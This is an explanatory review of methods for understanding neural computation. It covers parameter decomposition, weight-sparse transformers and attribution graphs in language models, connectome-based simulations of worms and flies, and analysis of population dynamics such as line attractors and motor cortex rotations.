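The adversary matters when two pieces cancel. Suppose piece A adds 3 to a word's score and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes every piece labeled unimportant at once would miss the error if A and B were among them. Removing only A lowers the score by 3, and removing only B raises it by 3. An adversary can remove either one alone, so both must count as important. An explanation that left them out would also fail to predict the effect of editing A.

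The same rule discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one general piece with several narrow ones pointing in similar directions, the adversary could leave them all on and make their combined output too large. In tests that varied the number of available pieces from half to four times that of the main decomposition, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in use in transcoders grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

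### A small language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They started with 38,912 possible pieces across its 24 main matrices, and 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, about 2 per cent, were important at each position in a text.

They compared the model's loss when different pieces were switched on. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word or piece of a word. They also found the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss, and expressed the compute used by then as a percentage of the total.

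| Version | Loss | Training compute recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All pieces on, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Less important pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

When the loss rises from 2.71 to 3.02, the typical probability the model assigns to the right answer falls from about 6.7 to 4.9 per cent. The change seems worse on the second measure because models improve quickly early in training and slowly afterwards. Replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million features recovered about 10 per cent, although the two models are too different to compare closely.

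The decomposition did much worse against a long adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are therefore essential to the model. The researchers say that complete robustness might not be desirable. But until they can say how much robustness is enough, a piece's importance depends partly on how long the adversary searches.

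The pieces also varied between training runs. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between pieces from two full decompositions of this model, even when the pieces are matched as closely as possible. This variation makes it hard to treat every piece as one of the network's own parts.

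In a comparison on the same model, parameter decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders for a given number of active parts. But it had an advantage because it was trained to match the model's final predictions, while the transcoders were trained to match the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods to match the same target, decomposition was no longer consistently better.

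It has a clear advantage in explaining attention, because the same procedure works on the matrices that produce queries and keys. The model's second attention layer used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs. One pair directed several heads' attention to recent words. Removing its query piece greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing almost any other query piece had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of this mechanism.

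### Why "her" follows "The princess lost"

In one case study, the model reads "The princess lost" and gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the pieces responsible, the researchers kept the decomposition fixed and learned new importances for this prediction alone, again removing pieces both randomly and adversarially. They needed 150 pieces to account for the prediction.

The largest contribution to "her" comes from a route that starts at "princess". Pieces in the first layer respond to the word, and the last attention layer carries a signal associated with women to the position of "lost". An output piece there raises the score of "her". Removing this piece from the original model changed its top prediction to "his". Another route starts at "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that can follow the verb.

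They also looked for a circuit in the more usual way, removing everything outside it without an adversary. This produced a circuit of only six pieces, nearly all from the same two routes, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. That was higher than in the whole model because the circuit left out the pieces that raise the probability of other words. But when an adversary chose which pieces outside the circuit to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-piece circuit.

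The six pieces are therefore enough to produce "her", but they don't explain how the model weighs it against the alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the earlier work on circuits, since most searches remove the rest of the network without using an adversary. But their test is severe, because the adversary can create combinations of weights that the model never uses. Some of the 150 pieces may be needed only to prevent failures that wouldn't occur in ordinary use.

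The method found 160 pieces for "The prince lost", including 95 of the princess circuit's 150 pieces at the same positions. The researchers then ran the princess prompt through the six-piece circuit for the prince, which predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates a woman.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece performs one operation, changing it should change that operation and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that activates on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but is mostly inactive on the same character elsewhere. To make the model finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", they kept the direction the piece reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that promotes "o". Changing the model's response to all colons would not have worked, because most colons aren't part of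 an emoticon.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) made an earlier attempt to link pieces of a model to particular facts. They decomposed GPT-2 small on only two sentences, "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and a similar one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Suppressing a direction linked to "Woods" in the first layer of neurons made "golf" much less likely. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so they had disrupted only the link from Woods to golf, not the reverse.

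A few sentences use only some of the possible directions in a model's activations, so decomposing the model on them alone doesn't determine what the pieces do along the other directions, and removing a piece can disrupt how the model handles unrelated text. Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by also training on ordinary text, with one large extra piece per matrix that handles everything outside the chosen examples. They applied this method to CSS, a language for styling web pages, and found 1,638 pieces in the four-layer model, with about 7 per cent of the compute needed for the full decomposition. With only these pieces, the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original's on CSS but broke down on other languages.

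Vigouroux and Sharkey also edited a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, excluding word embeddings. The model had learned the usual Python lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They swapped the directions written by a piece specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas". The edited model then completed the first line with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training did not optimise for pieces that could be swapped, so the result is good evidence that they had found the connections for these two lines. Short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit, though, and knowledge that a model stores in several places may be much harder to isolate.

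### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers with very few connections on Python code, rather than decomposing an ordinary network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

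They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 when they mean-ablated everything outside it. At that loss, circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

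1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second signal to the end of the string.
4. A positive signal there favours a double mark, and a negative one favours a single mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but among a hundred they average 0.02, so if this explanation is right, the model should fail to detect the nesting in a long list. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.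 The researchers hadn't built this weakness into the task, so finding it is good evidence for the circuit.

Sparse models with clear circuits like these need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

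They therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one with bridges, small networks trained to translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on colons had a weaker effect. Two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model are not enough to tell whether bridges could explain a large model.

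Small circuits may also be unfaithful. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from what the sparse models compute. Gao and colleagues' search is open to the same objection as the six-piece princess circuit, because it rewards any small set of parts that does the task when everything else is held at its average. They checked that removing the circuit badly damaged performance, but acknowledge that a stricter test is needed. Claims about individual connections may be better supported, since *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

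### Choosing between the three approaches

| | Attribution graphs | Parameter decomposition | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher explains | A substitute for the neurons, on one prompt | The original weights | A new network |
| Largest demonstration | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67 million weights in full; a somewhat larger model for chosen examples | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
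| Main threat to faithfulness | Errors, frozen attention and skipped steps | Failure under a long adversarial search | Circuits that do the task differently from the full network |
| Work left for a person | Labelling and grouping features, often hundreds per graph | Interpreting about 150 pieces for one predicted word | About a day for each of the simplest circuits |

Only attribution graphs have been used on a large commercial model, so they are the most practical source of hypotheses about such models. Their arrows need testing in the original model, as in the Sacramento experiment. Parameter decomposition is better for editing a network because each piece is already part of the network's weights. A weight-sparse network is easier to understand in detail, but what we can learn from it about an ordinary model depends on whether the two use similar mechanisms. Their shared error on long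 lists suggests that they sometimes do.

All three methods depend on a person or another language model to label what each part represents. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels in Claude's circuits for addition by running every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found that some were wrong. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two labels fit many of the same examples, but they put the feature at different steps of the calculation. Such a mistake would be much harder to find for a feature involved in refusing requests, because nobody can list every possible input.

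## Predicting function from a wiring diagram

Researchers tracing a circuit in a language model can read the exact weight of every connection. A connectome records which neurons form synapses with which, and how many, but leaves out much of what determines how one neuron affects the next. Several groups have filled these gaps by making assumptions or training models, then compared the resulting predictions with observations of living animals.

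### What the map leaves out

To make a connectome, researchers trace every neuron through electron-microscope images of thin slices of tissue. They can write the result as a table with a row and a column for each neuron, where each entry is the number of synapses between two neurons. The table for the fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 rows and columns, and most of its entries are 0.

The table doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. It also omits electrical synapses, where current flows directly between two cells. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond and can spread well beyond a synapse, are missing too. Synapses also change as an animal learns, but the preserved tissue shows them at only one moment.

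In 2012 the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the value of such maps at Columbia University. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations and give insight into perception and memory. Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection would still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour. The later microprocessor study is a good example for his side, since Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip but could not tell from it how the chip computed.

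In a 2013 commentary, Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann asked what, beyond a wiring diagram, researchers would need to know before they could build informative models. Marder is particularly concerned about electrical synapses. Two neurons can be connected by both chemical and electrical synapses, so a map of only the chemical ones may miss many parallel routes through a circuit.

Seung now also makes the more modest claim that the fly connectome has saved researchers years of work in finding the neurons behind a behaviour, because they no longer have to chase connections that don't exist. This is easier to defend, since a map can save that work without explaining how the circuit works. Whether it can do more depends on how well predictions from the wiring match measured activity.

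### Sending signals through a worm

Researchers could first make this comparison in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a wiring diagram dating from 1986. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons responded to light and glowed when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a laser, and recorded the others.

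Across 113 worms, the researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Their criterion was strict, so the true number is probably higher. But they also showed that in a large fraction of pairs connected by a direct synapse, the second neuron did not respond.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so the synapse count between two neurons isn't enough to predict how strongly one should affect the other. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts from the connectome, signs estimated from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

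The simulation may have had the wrong connection strengths and signs. The researchers tested this by choosing the values that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. They then studied mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can diffuse to distant cells. The wiring predicted activity somewhat better in these mutants, as expected if some signals in normal worms travel outside the synapses.

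The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. The shortest routes to them on the map take two or three steps and rely on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent. The three types also have receptors for peptides that RID releases.

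The engineered worms were less active than normal ones, and some of the simulation's assumptions may be wrong. But neither the RID result nor the observation of silent pairs with direct synapses depends on the simulation. It is less clear how far the finding extends to larger animals, because peptides take longer to diffuse through a bigger brain.

### One spiking rule for a whole fly brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tried to predict the activity of a fly's brain with very few additions to the wiring. They used the same rule for all 127,400 neurons in their model. If *v* is a neuron's voltage and *g* is the input from its synapses, then

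*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *v*₀)

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/τ

where *v*₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), *T* is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage returns to rest.

1. When a neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it contacts changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 mV per synapse. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.
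2. If a neuron's voltage reaches −45 mV, it fires too.
3. Its voltage returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose a neuron has 100 excitatory synapses onto a resting target. When the neuron fires once, *g* jumps by 27.5 mV, but the target's voltage rises by only 4.3 mV at its peak, about 9 milliseconds later. The target needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so it does not fire. If two such neurons fired together, the voltage would rise by 8.7 mV and the target would fire.

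The signs came from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated GABA and glutamate as inhibitory and all other transmitters as excitatory. They took the other values from earlier work but chose the 0.275 mV so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

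The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it still depends on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation before shuffling. They also tested predictions that they hadn't used to set up the model. In living flies, they made 106 types of neuron sensitive to light, then used light to activate one type at a time. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 made the fly extend it.

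In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95 per cent. But predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent, because only 14 of the 106 types extended the proboscis. The positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 out of 11 were correct.

The model also predicted that taste neurons named after the receptor Ir94e inhibit MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. This was surprising because earlier work had linked these neurons to attraction to low concentrations of salt. In living flies, activating the Ir94e neurons reduced proboscis extension to a weak sugar solution but not to a strong one. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

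As an independent test of the model, Shiu and colleagues used it to study how flies groom their antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses, respectively, onto a neuron called aBN1, which helps to trigger grooming. Only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1 in the model, and recordings from flies showed the same, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. A possible explanation is that JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. When the researchers silenced those three neurons in the model, JO-F could activate aBN1, but they had not yet tried this in a fly.

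Of the 164 predictions that could be checked, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent excluding the proboscis screen. One source of errors is that no neuron in the model fires without input, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another inhibitory neuron that normally inhibits an excitatory one. In the model, that other inhibitory neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing.

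The results also depend on the assumed signs. When Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer inhibited the proboscis. The 2026 review *Connectomes* calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring", since it runs under assumed dynamics in a single state, whereas a living brain has neuromodulators and changes as it learns.

### Training the unknown values

Another approach is to keep the wiring fixed and let training find the missing values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. Their model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The weight of each connection is

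sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse.

The signs came from gene expression and the synapse counts from the connectome. The strength was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for every connection between the same two types of neuron. They also assumed that neurons of one type share a resting voltage and response speed. That left 734 values to find, whereas a network without the connectome would have had well over a million.

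Training adjusted these values until the network could estimate how each part of a video was moving. A small added network computed this estimate from the neurons' activity at the current moment only, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models this way, without using recordings of neural activity, and then compared the models' predictions with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

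Some neurons in the fly respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Researchers had measured this preference in 32 neuron types. The models' median prediction was correct for all 32, and the model that performed best on the videos was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion. In the model, an edge moving in a T4 neuron's preferred direction excites the neuron before a delayed inhibitory signal arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so the two signals overlap and largely cancel.

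To test how much training contributed, the researchers kept the wiring and signs but chose the unknown values at random. These untrained models still predicted the preference for brightening or dimming well, but they predicted preferences for direction of motion poorly. Training was therefore needed mainly to predict direction preferences.

For T4c neurons, which detect upward motion, the 50 models fell into three groups. The Transmitter overstates how well the models agreed when it reports that activity in all 50 aligned almost entirely with the recordings.

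| Response of T4c neurons | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The models with the correct preference did best on the task, but by less than half a per cent over those with the opposite preference, so performance is a weak guide to which solution the fly uses. Recording from neurons helps much more. In models where T4c preferred upward motion, two of its inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, also responded correctly to brightening and dimming, but their preferences were reversed in models where T4c preferred downward motion. Recording from T4c would therefore be enough to choose the right solution for all three cell types.

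### When one map fits several patterns of activity

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of which solutions remain possible when researchers know a network's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. In the full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, they trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that represents the real nervous system and has the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. They found that the wiring often doesn't determine the activity, even when the network performs a specific task.

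A chain of two neurons is enough to show why. Input reaches neuron A, A excites neuron B, and B produces the output. At each time step, each neuron keeps a fixed fraction of its previous activity and adds whatever it receives. A connectome doesn't show this fraction. Suppose A receives a single pulse of 1. In one version, A keeps half of its activity and B keeps none, and in the other, B keeps half and A keeps none.

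| Version | A at steps 1 to 4 | B at steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps half, B keeps none | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ |
| A keeps none, B keeps half | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ |

The wiring and output are the same in both, so we can't use them to determine how A behaves. Recording B doesn't help either. Recording A for two steps shows how A behaves, and from that we can also work out how much B keeps. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the length of the chain. If ten neurons each keep a different fraction, those fractions can occur in 3,628,800 orders, all with the same output.

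According to a seminar listing for the work on World Wide (2024), recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can rank which neurons to record first. In the example, neuron A would rank first.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that function is easier to predict from a wiring diagram when connections are sparse. They built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same connections but unknown strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 per cent did. With even a noisy estimate of the strengths, it stayed above 0.9. These results are encouraging because real nervous systems are sparsely connected. However, signals in the test networks travelled only forwards, and loops like those in a brain could allow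 more solutions.

Recordings from flies also show problems with inferring a neuron's role from its connections. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin reported in a preprint that pairs of cell types with similar connections, such as an input from the same type, did not necessarily respond to similar visual stimuli. Even in the difference network from the first section, A and B receive the same inputs but respond to opposite cases. Currier and Clandinin also found that larger neurons didn't respond to proportionally larger parts of the visual field, contrary to what many models assume. Clandinin told The Transmitter that these models may give a sketch of what a brain area does but aren't useful at a finer resolution.

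Benjamin Cowley started from behaviour instead. Before the fly connectome existed, he built a model of the visual system from recordings of courting males. He trained it on how the males' behaviour changed when experimenters silenced particular types of neuron. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions. Cowley warns that a model forced to copy one fly's connectome exactly may miss general principles, since the wiring differs slightly between individuals.

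### Adding the nerve cord and a body

Until recently, researchers had mapped the fly's brain and its nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord, only in separate animals. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (*Nature*, 2026) presents a map of both in one female, with about 156,000 neurons. A separate project has mapped the central nervous system of a male. With either map, researchers can follow a path from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron within one animal. Neither map is quite complete, because both lack the lamina, an early stage of the visual system.

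Software traced the female's neurons, and 155 people spent about 39 person-years correcting its mistakes. Even so, only 18 per cent of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides. The map is still useful because the relative numbers of synapses between known cell types agree well with those in earlier maps.

The same paper estimates how much each neuron could influence every other. It treats a neuron's activity as a sum of its inputs, each weighted by its share of the neuron's input synapses. The resulting scores suggest that sensory neurons mostly influence motor neurons in the same part of the body, forming local loops that longer connections coordinate. But the calculation ignores signs, so strong inhibition and strong excitation get the same score. The paper calls the scores "no substitute for experiments".

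A model of antennal grooming led to one such experiment. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (John, 2026) describes how Gizem Özdil and colleagues built the model by combining the brain's wiring with training, as Lappalainen's team had done for vision. They used it to identify 10 types of neuron likely to be important for coordinating the movements. In the model, one inhibitory type, c23, appeared to suppress competing movements. When the researchers activated c23 in grooming flies, the flies stopped almost immediately, as the model had predicted. This shows that c23 can interrupt grooming. Özdil also calls it essential for grooming, but showing that would require silencing c23 and seeing grooming fail.

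In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) put the new map in a simulated body. Their preprint uses the female's wiring and Shiu's spiking rule, with no training. They first tested 15 pathways with known functions against criteria they had written down beforehand, and seven passed. As a rough guide, signals got through when a pathway supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input.

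The model fails to reproduce one step of a fly's escape because its wiring diagram omits an electrical connection. When a fly escapes, a neuron called the giant fibre activates a motor neuron for take-off. The giant fibre's chemical synapses supply only 0.5 per cent of the motor neuron's input, so the motor neuron doesn't fire in the model. In the animal, electrical synapses also connect the two neurons. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired. They knew to add it because earlier experiments had found the electrical connection.

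They then placed the simulated fly in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources behind walls.

| Simulated fly | Odour sources reached (%) |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95 |
| Rewired, with each neuron's connection counts and signs kept | 18 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7 |
| Measured wiring, with its leg commands replayed and the senses off | 2 |

The simulated fly's navigation depends on the measured wiring, sensory feedback, and rules that the researchers wrote to connect the nervous system to the body. One rule turns the firing of leg motor neurons into forward steps, so the wiring doesn't explain how the fly coordinates its legs. The rules can also make the simulated fly turn the wrong way. Stimulating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side, but the extra leg activity it produces in the model turns the simulated fly away.

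Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, has also presented a fly simulation with a body. Its claims need separate evidence, because the 2024 brain model had no body and Shiu and colleagues tested it mainly on taste and grooming. Lifelike movement would be weak evidence that a connectome is in control, since simulated flies can also walk under hand-written or trained controllers. Tests with a rewired brain and a replay with the senses off, like those in Minnick's preprint, would show how much of the behaviour comes from the wiring.

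## Describing activity across a population: geometry and dynamics

A simulation of the fly's brain gives a voltage for each of more than 100,000 neurons at every moment. Researchers can treat the activity of the whole population as a single state instead of following each neuron separately. The activities of *n* neurons at one moment are *n* numbers, which give the position of a point in *n*-dimensional space. The point moves as the activities change. A computation is then a path through this space, and explaining it means finding the rule that determines where the point goes next.

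### Drawing the path in a few dimensions

Nobody can draw a hundred dimensions, so researchers look for a few directions that capture most of the movement. The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts from the covariance matrix,

C = average of (**x** − **m**)(**x** − **m**)ᵀ,

where **x** is the population's state and **m** is its average. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. The amount of stretching is the variance along that direction.

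Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The first principal component is the direction (1, 1), in which both neurons rise together, with a variance of 9. The second is (1, −1), with a variance of 1. A plot of the first component alone keeps 90 per cent of the variance. But if the neurons rise together when the animal is alert, and the difference between them depends on which lever it will press, the plot does not show which lever the animal will choose.

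A good low-dimensional plot shows that the recorded neurons' activity varied mostly along a few directions during that task. The same neurons could vary in more ways during other tasks, since a task with only two movements requires little variation. The shape of the plotted path can also mislead. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA can produce wave-like components from smooth data that contain no oscillation. Like the matrix factorisation of the microprocessor, PCA summarises activity without revealing what produces it. To explain what produces the activity, researchers need a rule for how the population's state changes.

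### A circuit that remembers one number

A neuron's activity fades quickly without input, yet animals can remember something for many seconds. Feedback is one possible explanation. Let *x* be the activity of a small circuit, *T* the time constant with which it fades by itself, and *w* the strength with which it excites itself:

d*x*/d*t* = (−*x* + *wx* + input) / *T*.

With no input, *x* shrinks in proportion to e^(−(1 − *w*)*t*/*T*), so its time constant is *T*/(1 − *w*). The table shows what happens to a starting value of 1 when *T* is 100 milliseconds.

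| Feedback *w* | Time constant | Value after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 seconds | Almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 2 seconds | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 0.82 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| 1.05 | Grows instead of fading | 2.72 |

At *w* = 1, feedback exactly replaces what the circuit loses, so the circuit can hold any value of *x*. It also adds up its input over time, so an input of 1 lasting 100 milliseconds raises *x* by 1. But an error of 5 per cent in *w* makes the memory fade or grow within seconds.

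An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from nearby and then stays in. At *w* = 0.95 with no input, the only attractor is *x* = 0. At *w* = 1, every value of *x* is a resting state, and with a second neuron, such states can form an attractor. Suppose two neurons each receive feedback equal to the average of their activities. They are resting at (1, 1) when an experimenter briefly excites the first, moving the state to (3, 1). The difference between their activities fades with the ordinary time constant of 100 milliseconds, but the average doesn't change, so they settle at (2, 2). The resting states form a line, so researchers call them a line attractor.

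A steady input from elsewhere could also hold two neurons at (1, 1) without feedback, and recordings of the resting activity would look the same. But those neurons would return to (1, 1) after the same disturbance, so disturbing the circuit shows whether it maintains the value by itself.

### Finding the resting states of a trained network

For a recurrent network, an artificial network whose neurons feed back on one another over time, researchers know the rule exactly. The rule may still involve hundreds of interacting neurons. David Sussillo and Omri Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a way to analyse such networks:

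1. Write the rule as d**x**/d*t* = F(**x**), with any input held constant.
2. Starting from many states that the network visits, search for states where ½‖F(**x**)‖² is as small as possible. If it reaches zero, the state is a fixed point and doesn't change. If it is merely small, the state changes slowly.
3. Near each such point, replace F with a linear approximation, using the table of its partial derivatives.
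4. Find the eigenvalues of that table. Disturbances fade along directions with negative eigenvalues, grow along those with positive ones, and persist where the eigenvalue is close to zero. Pairs of complex eigenvalues produce rotation.

For example, the rule d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The derivative, 1 − 3*x*², is 1 at the middle point and −2 at the other two. A state near 0 therefore moves away to −1 or 1 and stays there, so the system can store one bit.

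Sussillo and Barak trained a network to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, with saddle points between them. A saddle point attracts the network's state from most directions but repels it along a few. An input pulse changes the memory by pushing the state past a saddle point, and the state then settles at the next stable point.

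### Choosing between colour and motion

Valerio Mante and colleagues (2013) used this method in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Monkeys watched moving coloured dots and reported either the direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The population's state in the prefrontal cortex changed with both colour and motion, whichever the monkey had to report, so the irrelevant information still reached this area.

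The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task, and its activity followed similar paths. Fixed-point analysis found an approximate line attractor for each cue, on which the network accumulated evidence for its choice. A version with three variables shows how it could ignore evidence that it still represents. Let *a* be the accumulated evidence, *m* the activity caused by motion, and *k* the activity caused by colour. When the task is to report motion,

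d*a*/d*t* = *m*/*T*, d*m*/d*t* = −*m*/*T* and d*k*/d*t* = −*k*/*T*.

If a burst of dots sets *m* and *k* to 1, both are equally visible in the population's activity and then fade. As *m* fades, it adds a total of 1 to *a*, while *k* leaves *a* unchanged. When the task is to report colour, *k* replaces *m* in the first equation. In the trained network, the cue moved the whole state to a region where the neurons responded differently to small changes, and this changed which evidence reached the line.

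The match between network and monkey makes this mechanism plausible, but other mechanisms could produce similar choices. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Marino Pagan and colleagues worked out a family of recurrent solutions to this kind of task. Their results suggest that individual rats use different mixtures of these solutions, which would be a case of degeneracy within one species.

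### Rotations in motor cortex

Fixed-point analysis needs the equations, so researchers studying a brain have to estimate them from recordings. Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues (2012) did this for reaching monkeys in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*. They subtracted the average over all the reaches from the motor cortex activity, used PCA to reduce the result to a few dimensions, and fitted the equation d**x**/d*t* = M**x**. They required M to equal −Mᵀ, which allows only rotations. This equation described a good part of the activity. The state rotated in the same direction for different reaches, from a starting point set while the monkey prepared to move. Churchland and colleagues suggested that the brain builds movements, including non-rhythmic ones, from rhythmic patterns that motor cortex generates.

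But rotation can have a much simpler cause. Suppose neuron A switches on, then neuron B switches on, then A switches off, and finally B switches off. The state moves in a loop from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), even if the neurons aren't connected and merely respond to the same event at different delays. Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued in 2019 that such sequences could explain the rotations.

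Gamaleldin Elsayed and Cunningham had tested a related objection in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They generated artificial recordings that matched the real ones in their averages and in their correlations across time, neurons and reaches, but were otherwise random. Linear dynamics fitted the real recordings from motor cortex better than they fitted the artificial ones. Smooth activity and ordinary tuning therefore don't fully explain the result. A fixed order of firing might, because it is a joint pattern across neurons and time, which the artificial recordings didn't have to preserve.

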